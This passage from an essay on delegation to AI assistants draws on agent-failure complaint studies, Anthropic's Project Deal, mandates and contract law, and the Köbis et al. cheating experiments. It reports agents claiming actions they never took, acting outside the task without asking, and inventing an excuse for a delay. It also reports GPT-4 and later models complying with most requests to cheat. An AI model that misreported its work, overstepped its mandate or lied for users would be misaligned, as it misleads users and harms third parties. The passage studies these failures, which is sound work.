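| Termination and resources | 1,921 | 29.0% | Running on without progress (1,017) |
| Adherence | 1,778 | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (863) |
| Misrepresentation | 1,148 | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (679) |
| Limits of autonomy | 1,037 | 15.7% | Working outside the task (498) |
| Social norms | 449 | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than is warranted (237) |
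| Exposure of information | 163 | 2.5% | The group has only one kind |
| Deceptive optimisation | 127 | 1.9% | The group has only one kind |

Failures occur at every step after the instruction. Some agents made needlessly complicated plans. Others departed from approved plans, which accounted for 763 of the failures. One agent, caught in a loop, apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Users also complained about the balance between acting and asking that Bratman and colleagues had described. Agents took serious steps without asking in 276 cases and asked when they should have carried on in 81.

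The 679 false reports of completed work are the most troubling for review. One user later discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. Someone who reads only the agent's summary cannot catch a false report like this.

Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of complaints, while the share involving termination and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people may be handing over longer tasks as models get better at following instructions. These figures do not measure how often agents fail, because people post only about failures they notice and choose to report, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running models.

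Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 people who used agents often. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Each of the 73 then read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds. For every kind, at least one reader said they had experienced it. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, though none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. This is a problem for self-reflectiveness, because a user has to remember how an assistant behaved to decide whether she relies on it too much.

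Participants also tended to rate a failure as more serious when they thought it harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). They rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most serious. Only 5 of 17 people had experienced the first and 1 of 14 the second, so these ratings were largely guesses. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible. Mittal and colleagues compare this with other research in which risks seem greater when described than when experienced. Another, simpler reason may be that people can report only the failures they noticed, which leaves out the hidden ones.

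Participants most often proposed changing their instructions as a long-term remedy, which accounted for 36 per cent of the strategies. For misrepresentation, they tended to propose checking the work by hand. One participant threw away everything an agent had done and redid it personally, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious and expected to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues recommend that interfaces preview the agent's plan, organise its progress by goal while it works, and afterwards show evidence such as screenshots. The evidence would help most with false reports, because the user would no longer depend on the agent's own account.

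### Judging the result

An honest report can leave the user unable to judge the work because it does not show what a better assistant would have achieved. *Project Deal* could make this comparison because Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods.

The experiment took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office in December 2025, and each of the 69 employees had a budget of $100. In two of the markets, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that employees exchanged the goods in person. It produced the 186 deals, from more than 500 listed items. The employees did not know which market was real until they had completed a survey.

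In the two mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Anthropic found 44 items that Opus sold in one of these markets and Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. One was a lab-grown ruby, which Opus sold for $65 and Haiku for $35. Across all 782 sales in the four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12 and mean of $20.05, but Anthropic cautions that this estimate may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding promising deals. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but that difference was not statistically significant.

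The participants hardly seemed to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. They were slightly, but not significantly, more satisfied with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because at least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level. A participant might also reasonably prefer a market where she overpaid for something she really wanted. The fairness ratings are more persuasive. Participants had also seen their results from all four markets, so they had a better chance of spotting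 a difference than an ordinary user with a single sale. But they were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and may have been unusually well disposed to them. Forty-six per cent said they would pay for such a service.

People can misjudge the help they get, even in work they know well. Alenezi cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

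Satisfaction is a poor guide to how well an assistant has represented someone. In an invented example, an owner tells an assistant to sell her bicycle for at least $150, and it gets $190. Another owner, with an identical bicycle, the same minimum and an equally willing buyer, uses a different assistant, which gets $165. Both assistants followed their instructions, and both owners are satisfied because they got more than their minimum. The second owner was represented worse, by $25, but no one could tell that from her satisfaction.

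Suppose each buyer would have paid up to $200. The assistants then had $50 to bargain over, and the first won 80 per cent of it while the second won only 30 per cent. But if the second buyer would not have gone above $165, the second assistant got the best price possible. The owner sees the same $165 in both cases, which is Arrow's point about outcomes. She can compare the price with her $150 floor to see whether the assistant obeyed her, but not to see how well it bargained. To judge that, she could look up what similar bicycles have sold for, or read the messages to see how quickly the assistant dropped its price. Either would use some of the time she had hoped to save.

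## Acting without being asked, and acting in the user's name

Bandura wrote in 2001 that people who use proxies try to get others to act "at their behest". A user who tells an assistant to sell her bicycle fits this description, since nothing happens until she asks. But some assistants now watch for things to do and start on them unprompted. Such an assistant may move a user's dentist's appointment or answer her landlord before she knows there is anything to answer. She switched the assistant on and perhaps told it what she cares about, but she never asked for that reply.

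### From one request to days of work

A single instruction, such as "sell the bicycle for at least $60", ties the action closely to the request. It covers one task, and the assistant's authority ends when the bicycle is sold. With a standing instruction, such as "accept any offer above $60 for anything in the garage", the owner authorises deals that she cannot yet foresee. She chose the condition, so she knows what will prompt the assistant to act, but not when. If the assistant starts tasks itself, she knows neither what will prompt it to act nor when. Asked only to help keep the house tidy, it might notice the bicycle in a photograph and list it for sale.

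A user can also lose track of a task that she did ask for. During a long job, an assistant sets its own sub-goals, and each may lead to others. To get a better price for the bicycle, it might decide to have the gears repaired, then book a mechanic and pay a deposit. The repair helps with the sale, but the owner might have refused to spend the money.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may be much quicker.

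In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A user can therefore type a request in a minute and set off work that would take a professional more than three working days, with all the small decisions it involves.

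The 27-hour figure is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given amount does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond half an hour.

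METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. It does not show that an assistant could manage a family's affairs for 27 hours. An assistant may also finish a task in a way the user would not have accepted.

### Initiative under a mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) sets out a theory of how an assistant could take the initiative and still act for someone. It begins with what Dias Ferreira calls the activation problem. Before an always-present assistant works out how to do something, it must decide whether to do anything, when, and in what way. It might act, ask, remind, wait, pass the matter to someone else, or deliberately do nothing.

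Suppose an assistant picks up a critical warning from a system at the user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because she has not moved for hours, all within a few minutes. Dias Ferreira thinks it should raise the work warning at once, hold the health alert until she pauses, and summarise the messages later. But if the messages said that one of her children was hurt and on the way to hospital, they should come first, and the assistant might send the work warning to a colleague. Noticing all three signals is not enough to serve her well if the assistant interrupts her for each one.

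A fixed rule cannot sort such cases well, because the same event may be trivial one day and urgent the next. The assistant has to estimate how much a situation matters to this user now and what kind of response it calls for, a judgement Dias Ferreira calls affective-conative inference. The term does not imply that the assistant feels anything. The assistant needs information about the world, its own state (such as its unfinished tasks) and the user's condition. It can only infer her condition from outward signs, such as her typing or readings from a wearable device, so Dias Ferreira requires that the estimate stay provisional and open to her correction.

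In Dias Ferreira's theory, an agent is delegated at a given time if someone holds a mandate over it that they can revoke, and autonomous if no one does. It doesn't matter whether a person or the agent came up with its goals or task. For example, a coding agent finishing a job for a developer is delegated, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous. Dias Ferreira calls delegation "symbiotic" when the mandate continues from one task to the next and the assistant keeps following the user's situation.

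Holding the mandate is different from owning the assistant. A company may run the assistant while a customer holds the mandate. If she revokes it, the assistant loses its authority to act for her but keeps running, and the company can shut it down whether or not she agrees.

Dias Ferreira thus relaxes Bandura's condition so that the user does not have to request each act, as long as she has authorised the range of acts the assistant chooses from. People already treat human helpers this way. A good secretary who hears that her employer's train has broken down will cancel his next meeting without asking, and he would be annoyed if she waited for instructions.

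The theory is harder to apply to what an assistant leaves undone. Dias Ferreira counts deliberate restraint as behaviour and wants a record of it. Without one, the restraint is a form of hidden action, because the user cannot tell a message the assistant judged unimportant from one that never arrived. But reading a list of everything the assistant decided not to mention may be no less work than reading the messages themselves. Dias Ferreira reports no experiments, so it remains an open question how well an assistant can make these judgements and how many mistakes a user would tolerate.

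### Keeping delegation explicit and revocable

Users have to judge whether an assistant kept to its mandate from what they remember authorising and what they see it do. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* reflects this by defining delegation fidelity as the match users perceive between the contract they believe they set and the behaviour they later experience. The article proposes that four design features raise it: the user can specify the contract well, the assistant is capable of the task in that setting, its workings are visible, and there is a way to recover when something goes wrong.

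Perceived fidelity should help predict whether people keep using an assistant, complain or switch to another. It is a poor test of whether the assistant stayed within its mandate, because both sides of the comparison are the user's beliefs. The model in Anthropic's market that invented a house move to explain a delay may have seemed perfectly faithful to its user, who had no reason to suspect anything. A user who has forgotten that she allowed purchases of up to $50 may feel betrayed by an assistant that spent $45. Dias Ferreira's standard concerns the authority the user actually granted, which a stored record of the mandate could settle in both cases.

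Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, is stricter about where that authority comes from. Microsoft's Copilot Actions can already book restaurants and buy tickets while the user does something else. Mateescu argues that using such a product, or accepting its general terms, is not enough to authorise what it does. Users must be able to choose which activities they hand over, and to suspend, change or revoke the authority later. An assistant that gets its powers from default settings does not meet this condition, even if it does everything well.

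Mateescu adds four further conditions. The assistant's scope needs limits, such as a maximum price or a list of decisions that require fresh permission. Users must be able to work out what it did and under which authority, and to interrupt, revise or refuse what it does. They must also keep the practical abilities needed to supervise it. These demands are sensible, but they work against the purpose of an assistant that acts without being asked. Someone who goes through forty permission settings has authorised each activity explicitly, but this could take an evening, and many people will accept all the settings at once instead.

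Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, ties the AI's actions more closely to the user's approval. Self++ is a design for AI in extended reality, which adds digital images to a person's surroundings or replaces the surroundings altogether. Under this design, a system should be transparent about what it intends to do, adapt its support as the user's skills change, and let the user endorse, contest or override what it does. In the role that Piumsomboon calls the Agentic Worker, the AI proposes an action, and a person approves it and can undo it. For example, an air traffic control manager oversees a queue of routes that the AI has drafted. The AI passes conflicts back for someone to handle by hand, and the manager can reverse any clearance before it goes out.

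The last detail shows that some actions can't be fully undone. A draft is easy to withdraw, but once a pilot has acted on a clearance, or a buyer has set off for the seller's house, the user can only try to repair the damage. Revoking the assistant's mandate only protects her against later actions. It would make sense to give an assistant a wide mandate for things she can reverse, such as tidying her calendar, and a narrow one for sales, payments and messages to other people.

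### Whether a broad mandate expresses an intention

Suppose a user tells her AI assistant to "get rid of things I don't use", and it sells the bicycle that has stood in the hallway for two years. She did not decide to sell the bicycle, but she would probably agree that she meant things like it. The assistant then sells her late father's guitar, which she doesn't use either. The guitar fits her words just as well, but she never intended to part with it.

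A broad mandate can express an intention, since people often form broad intentions. In Bratman's terms, someone who intends to clear her house before moving has a partial plan. She has settled on an end and left the details open, but her intention already excludes some ways of filling them in. Much of what it excludes goes unstated when she asks for help. A sister helping her would keep the guitar because she remembers who played it, while an assistant would have to know this or recognize that it should ask.

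A mandate can also be so broad that it hardly guides the assistant. If the user says "do whatever you think is best for me", her instruction does not favour selling the bicycle over keeping it. She then resembles the nephew whose uncle pays off his debts unprompted. She may be better off, but the assistant's judgement produced the result. People who give a pension fund wide discretion arguably still exercise proxy agency, because the fund normally has a stated objective and limits on risk, it reports to its members, and they can often choose another. Without these conditions, the saver has only handed over the money.

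A useful test is whether the mandate would have led the assistant to act differently if the user had wanted something else. An owner who wanted to keep her garage full of old bicycles would not have told an assistant to clear it, so the instruction carries some information about what she wants. An instruction to do whatever is best fails the test, unless the assistant has learned her preferences in some other way. If it has, she may influence what it does through years of earlier choices, many of which she never meant as instructions. But agency in Bandura's sense requires doing something intentionally, and she did not choose a restaurant in 2024 in order to authorise a booking in 2026.

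Mandates also go out of date. The owner may tell the assistant in January to clear the garage, then take up cycling again in June. Unless she remembers giving the instruction and knows what the assistant is doing, her failure to revoke it doesn't show that she still agrees with it. Neither is certain when the assistant works in the background. A mandate that lapsed after a few months unless she renewed it would be a nuisance, but the assistant would no longer treat her silence as consent.

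### When the assistant's act counts as the user's

So far we have used the mandate to decide whether the user influenced the outcome. Whether she performed the act is a separate question. When an assistant writes "I'll take $165" from her account, the buyer will assume she has accepted his offer, whether or not she has read it.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), explained how one person's act can count as someone else's. His main example is a group that announces something through a spokesperson. When she reads the statement, the group has made an announcement, even if the other members are asleep. This looks like a counterexample to a view Ludwig finds attractive, that a group does something only when all its members contribute.

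Ludwig answers with constitutive rules, which make an activity possible. Pushing a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only because people are playing by the rules of chess. Similarly, a woman reading into a microphone makes a company's announcement only because people accept her as its spokesperson. Philosophers call such a role a status function because what she can do in it depends on the status people give her, not just on her physical abilities. The company's members contribute to the announcement by giving her the role, so it expresses the agency of them all.

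Bandura's account is causal: the principal secures an outcome by influencing the helper. The two accounts can give different answers. A worker who persuades a reporter to write about unsafe machinery exercises proxy agency in Bandura's sense, but the article is the reporter's statement, not hers. If a spokesperson misreads her notes and gives the wrong date for a factory's closure, she has arguably still announced that date for the company, which will have to issue a correction, even though nobody there influenced her to say it.

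Ludwig wrote about people, but things without minds, such as banknotes, can also have status functions. An assistant could therefore act in a user's name if she gave it that role and others accepted it in that role. A buyer who thinks he is writing to the owner has not accepted her assistant, because he does not know that it exists. A shop might know about the assistant and refuse to deal with it, in which case the user cannot confer the role on her own.

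The difference also explains how an assistant can act in someone's name but against her wishes, for example by selling the bicycle for less than the owner's minimum price.

### Electronic agents in contract law

US contract law allowed for automated dealing long before today's AI assistants existed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without review by a person. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. Two AI assistants could therefore agree on the sale of a bicycle without either user knowing about it at the time.

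The drafters' official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool and, as a general rule, makes whoever employs a tool responsible for the results. The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act autonomously, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound. The act does not explain when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

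Attribution matters most when the assistant goes beyond its instructions. If the owner's brother had accepted $40 against her orders, she would generally be bound by the sale only if she had given the buyer reason to think he had authority, or if she later approved it. If an assistant is treated as a tool, she may be bound more easily, because the question of authority doesn't arise for a tool. This seems harsh if the assistant has as much discretion as the brother did.

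In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that gives users some protection. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under this rule, a buyer who got a $2,000 bicycle for $2 would have trouble keeping it, but one who paid $40 for a $60 bicycle probably would not. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

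Courts have more often considered businesses whose systems speak to customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before a British Columbia tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, and the tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

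The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and it rests on negligent misrepresentation, not on a general rule about whose act a chatbot's answer is. Still, it shows why a company cannot easily disown the answers of a chatbot it uses to speak for it. Air Canada put the chatbot on its website, and customers had no reason to think it did not speak for the airline. It is less clear what reasonable care would require of a private person, who did not build her assistant and cannot test it.

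### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on assistants that shop for users concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, and objected that the assistant did not identify itself in a way that let Amazon block it.

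Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set it aside on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers.

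Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about whose act the shopping was. Perplexity compared its assistant to an ordinary browser that fills in an address at checkout, and said the software had no intent beyond the user's directions. Amazon replied that the assistant acted autonomously and took its directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions were Perplexity's. Smith reasoned that the federal law applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. Because only the browser on the user's computer communicated with Amazon's servers, it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

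The ruling supports the tool view for one legal purpose, and Smith deliberately limited it to that purpose. The court did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law, or whether on other facts it might control the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers itself. The decision also did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Nothing in the ruling establishes that everything an assistant does is the user's act, and the finding that a user accessed a website does not settle whether she intended each purchase.

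On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected the company's latest bid to keep the assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), leaving the August ruling in place. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, that Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store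 customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage.

Amazon's spokesperson compared such assistants to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Ludwig's account helps to explain the dispute. A customer can give Muse a mandate to shop for her, but Amazon refuses to accept it in that role. The customer has a point, since a shop would not normally ask whether she or her brother chose the toothpaste. But Amazon has the better argument about disclosure, because it cannot decide whether to deal with an assistant it cannot recognise.

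A contract claim may leave users worse off than the hacking claim did. If the user is the one who enters the shop, she also agreed to its conditions and may be breaking them by sending an assistant. It is reasonable to hold that against her if she typed "buy this on Amazon", but harder if her assistant noticed that she was low on toothpaste and chose the shop itself.

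## Moral self-control when the work is delegated

The seller may hold herself responsible for a sale, whatever a court decides about whose act it was. Suppose the bicycle's frame has a hairline crack, and a buyer asks whether the bicycle has ever been damaged. If the owner answers him herself, she has to choose between telling the truth and lying, but if her assistant answers, she may never learn that he asked.

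Self-reactiveness, the process in which people monitor their conduct, judge it by their own standards and react, normally keeps them honest at such a moment. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, adds that much of this process happens before people act. The owner expects to think badly of herself if she lies, so she mentions the crack. He held that these reactions govern moral conduct more than abstract reasoning does. A person who knows that lying is wrong can therefore still lie if she doesn't have that reaction.

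When an assistant haggles for the owner, she can still monitor her instruction, but she sees the messages only if she looks. She compares "sell it for at least $60" with her standards and finds nothing wrong, because the instruction is honest. If the assistant then tells the buyer that the cracked frame is sound, she may be ashamed when she finds out, but she did not expect that shame, so it could not have restrained her. She could regain this self-control by reading the messages or by telling the assistant to disclose the crack. Both take some effort, whereas someone who types a lie herself can hardly avoid noticing it.

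### Moral disengagement

The self-regulatory loop works only when something activates it, and people can switch off their self-censure while keeping their standards. Bandura called this moral disengagement and listed eight mechanisms for it, which act at four points in the process.

| Point | Mechanism | What a seller hiding the crack might think |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Moral justification | The money is for my children |
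| | Euphemistic labelling | It's just good marketing |
| | Advantageous comparison | Car dealers hide far worse |
| Her part in it | Displacement of responsibility | The assistant wrote that, not me |
| | Diffusion of responsibility | Lots of people had a hand in this |
| The effects | Disregard or distortion of consequences | The frame will probably hold |
| The victim | Dehumanisation | Bargain hunters are vultures |
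| | Attribution of blame | He should have checked it himself |

Bandura thought the mechanisms that redefine the conduct were the most effective, since they can make a person proud of a wrong. But a seller can use those just as easily without an assistant. Delegation mainly affects how she views her own role and how much she sees of the effects.

People usually displace responsibility onto those above them. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Bandura cites, an authority told participants to punish someone and said that he took full responsibility, and many obeyed. A user gives the orders, so she would have to displace responsibility onto the assistant instead. Bandura's remarks about people in authority fit her better than the experiments do. He wrote that outside the laboratory they seldom order wrongdoing openly. They hint at it, avoid questions whose answers would incriminate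 them, and blame overzealous subordinates if it is discovered. He called this "sanctioning by indirection" and thought it protected their self-respect as well as their reputation. A user who asks for the best possible price and never asks how the assistant got it is in much the same position, though she may be entirely innocent.

Responsibility becomes diffuse when several people share a task. Bandura observed that each part of a divided job can seem harmless, and that people attend to the details of their own part. The owner named a price, a company trained a general-purpose model, and neither wrote the sentence about the frame. Philosophers debate whether dividing work this way can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible, but a person may feel less responsible even when she is clearly accountable.

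People also find it easier to harm someone they can't see. Milgram's participants obeyed less as the victim's pain became more evident, and Bandura cites research in which even a strong sense of responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm. If an assistant reports only "sold for $70", the user doesn't see any harm done in making the sale and so doesn't have to ignore it.

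Some people avoid an explanation of an AI's decision even when one is available. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) ran two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people saw an AI's decision and could then choose to read an explanation. Most chose to read it. But people who were motivated to defend their existing views asked for the explanation less often, especially when they disagreed with the AI's decision on a moral question. An assistant's offer to explain its decisions may therefore be least useful to the users who most need to check them.

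### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what people ask a machine to do when it can lie for them. They used a die-roll task that has appeared in hundreds of studies and predicts behaviour such as fare-dodging. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, totalling 35, so a participant who reported honestly earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

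In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to one of four ways of reporting. Some reported the rolls themselves, and 95 per cent were honest. Others wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each number on the die, and about 75 per cent were honest. A third group chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine on: one accurate, one with occasional cheating and one consisting entirely of sixes. About half chose the accurate set. The rest set the machine's goal on a seven-point dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and about 15 per cent chose accuracy.

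In a second study of 801 people, participants who were offered a machine could choose to report for themselves instead. About half delegated, regardless of how they could instruct the machine, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study. This comparison is weaker because the people who chose to delegate may have differed from those who did not, but the first study avoided this problem by giving people no choice.

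The figure for the dial needs careful reading because the researchers counted anyone who moved it even one notch from accuracy as cheating. The participants don't seem to have set it at random, although random settings would land on accuracy one time in seven, or 14 per cent, which is very close to the observed rate. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated to the fullest extent, far more than random settings would produce. Köbis and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

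### Disengagement, deniability or permission

Köbis and colleagues say their results fit theories of moral disengagement, but they based their prediction on plausible deniability. A participant who turns a dial towards profit has not told the machine to lie, so she need not see herself as a liar or look like one to others. The two explanations overlap, since the authorities who act indirectly in Bandura's account also preserve their deniability.

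Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote rules, a drop the researchers had not expected. Deniability alone does not explain it, because someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has spelled out the lie. Displaced responsibility could account for it, because the machine files the false report. Another possible explanation is that people who write rules can decide once, in advance, whereas people who report for themselves face the choice ten times, with the true number in front of them.

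Bandura's theory of moral disengagement also predicts that people cheat more because they censure themselves less. Köbis and colleagues asked participants afterwards about guilt and responsibility, among other things, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. Their experiments therefore show that people behave as the theory predicts, but not that their self-censure had weakened.

Another possible explanation is that the dial seemed to grant permission, since an experimenter who offers a setting called "maximize profit" might appear to approve of it. The researchers relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the results held. So the original wording was not responsible, but the new dial still presented profit as a legitimate goal. A better check would label the top setting "report a six every time", which would keep the permission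 but remove the deniability. If people still turned the dial up, permission would be the more likely explanation.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, measured responsibility in a task where participants had nothing to gain. Across two experiments, 5,639 people could choose between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or hand the choice over without learning the outcome. In the larger experiment, 28 per cent handed it over when they could delegate to an AI, and 18 per cent when they could delegate to another person. Those who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and those who delegated to an AI rated it about a quarter of a point lower still. Delegating may not have caused the difference, because people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been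 more willing to delegate.

The evidence on beliefs is stronger because it comes from random assignment. Some participants knew their decision could lead to a real donation, while others knew it was hypothetical. When the available delegate was an AI, people rated AI's moral ability at 2.81 out of 5 if the decision was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When the delegate was a person, the average rating was 2.47 in both cases. People apparently thought a little better of AI when they had a reason to leave a real decision to it. They knew nothing about how this AI worked, and it was a neural network trained on other participants' choices. This looks like moral disengagement, though the effect is small.

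Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no such effect. They had people decide how to divide money jointly with either another person or a machine, and the type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty people felt. The results may disagree because sharing a decision differs from handing it over. The "moral shield" hypothesis also concerns the feeling that an act was not one's own, which is different from feeling less responsible for it.

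### The proxy's own conscience

A human proxy also has a self-regulation loop. If the owner asks her brother to say that the frame is sound, he may refuse, or he may agree and then point out the crack when the buyer arrives. When one person asks another to lie, either one's conscience can therefore prevent the lie. The requester's conscience may be weaker than usual because she is not telling the lie herself, but the proxy's is fully engaged because he is the one who has to tell it.

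Köbis and colleagues tested this by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll task, once for a human helper and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the participants who wrote them. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans, although they had predicted it. Some requests in these studies were blunt and others were indirect. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who wrote "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another told the helper to do what it thought right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

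The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The people could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted full cheating, people complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent. Neither the people nor GPT-4 were told whether an instruction was meant for a person or a machine, and the gap remained when people received instructions written for machines and GPT-4 received instructions written for people. In a further test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent.

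A tax study repeated the comparison in a setting where cheating deprived a charity of money. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Here the 695 people who wrote instructions did ask machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83 per cent of the income and human helpers to declare 85 per cent. When the writer wanted to declare nothing, human helpers complied 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4 61 per cent.

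In the tax study, human proxies often reduced a lie instead of refusing to tell it. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that, when asked to declare no income, people and GPT-4 each declared all of it in 35 per cent of cases. People declared part of it in 39 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 in only 4 per cent. Some of the people who declared part may just have been unsure what the person instructing them wanted. In the die-roll task, by contrast, many people reported honestly when asked to cheat fully.

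Human helpers do not always have scruples, as Milgram's participants showed. Bandura wrote that the best functionaries have a strong sense of duty to their superiors but "feel no personal responsibility for the harm they cause". This description fits GPT-4's behavior in the die-roll task fairly well, though GPT-4 presumably felt no sense of duty either.

Köbis and colleagues tried to reduce the models' cheating on users' behalf by adding written warnings to either the model's background instructions or the end of the user's message. A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity worked on GPT-4 in the die-roll task but had much less effect on the three newer models. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. This is not much help in practice, because a user who wants to cheat won't add the ban, and a company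 can't write a specific ban for every task its assistant might do.

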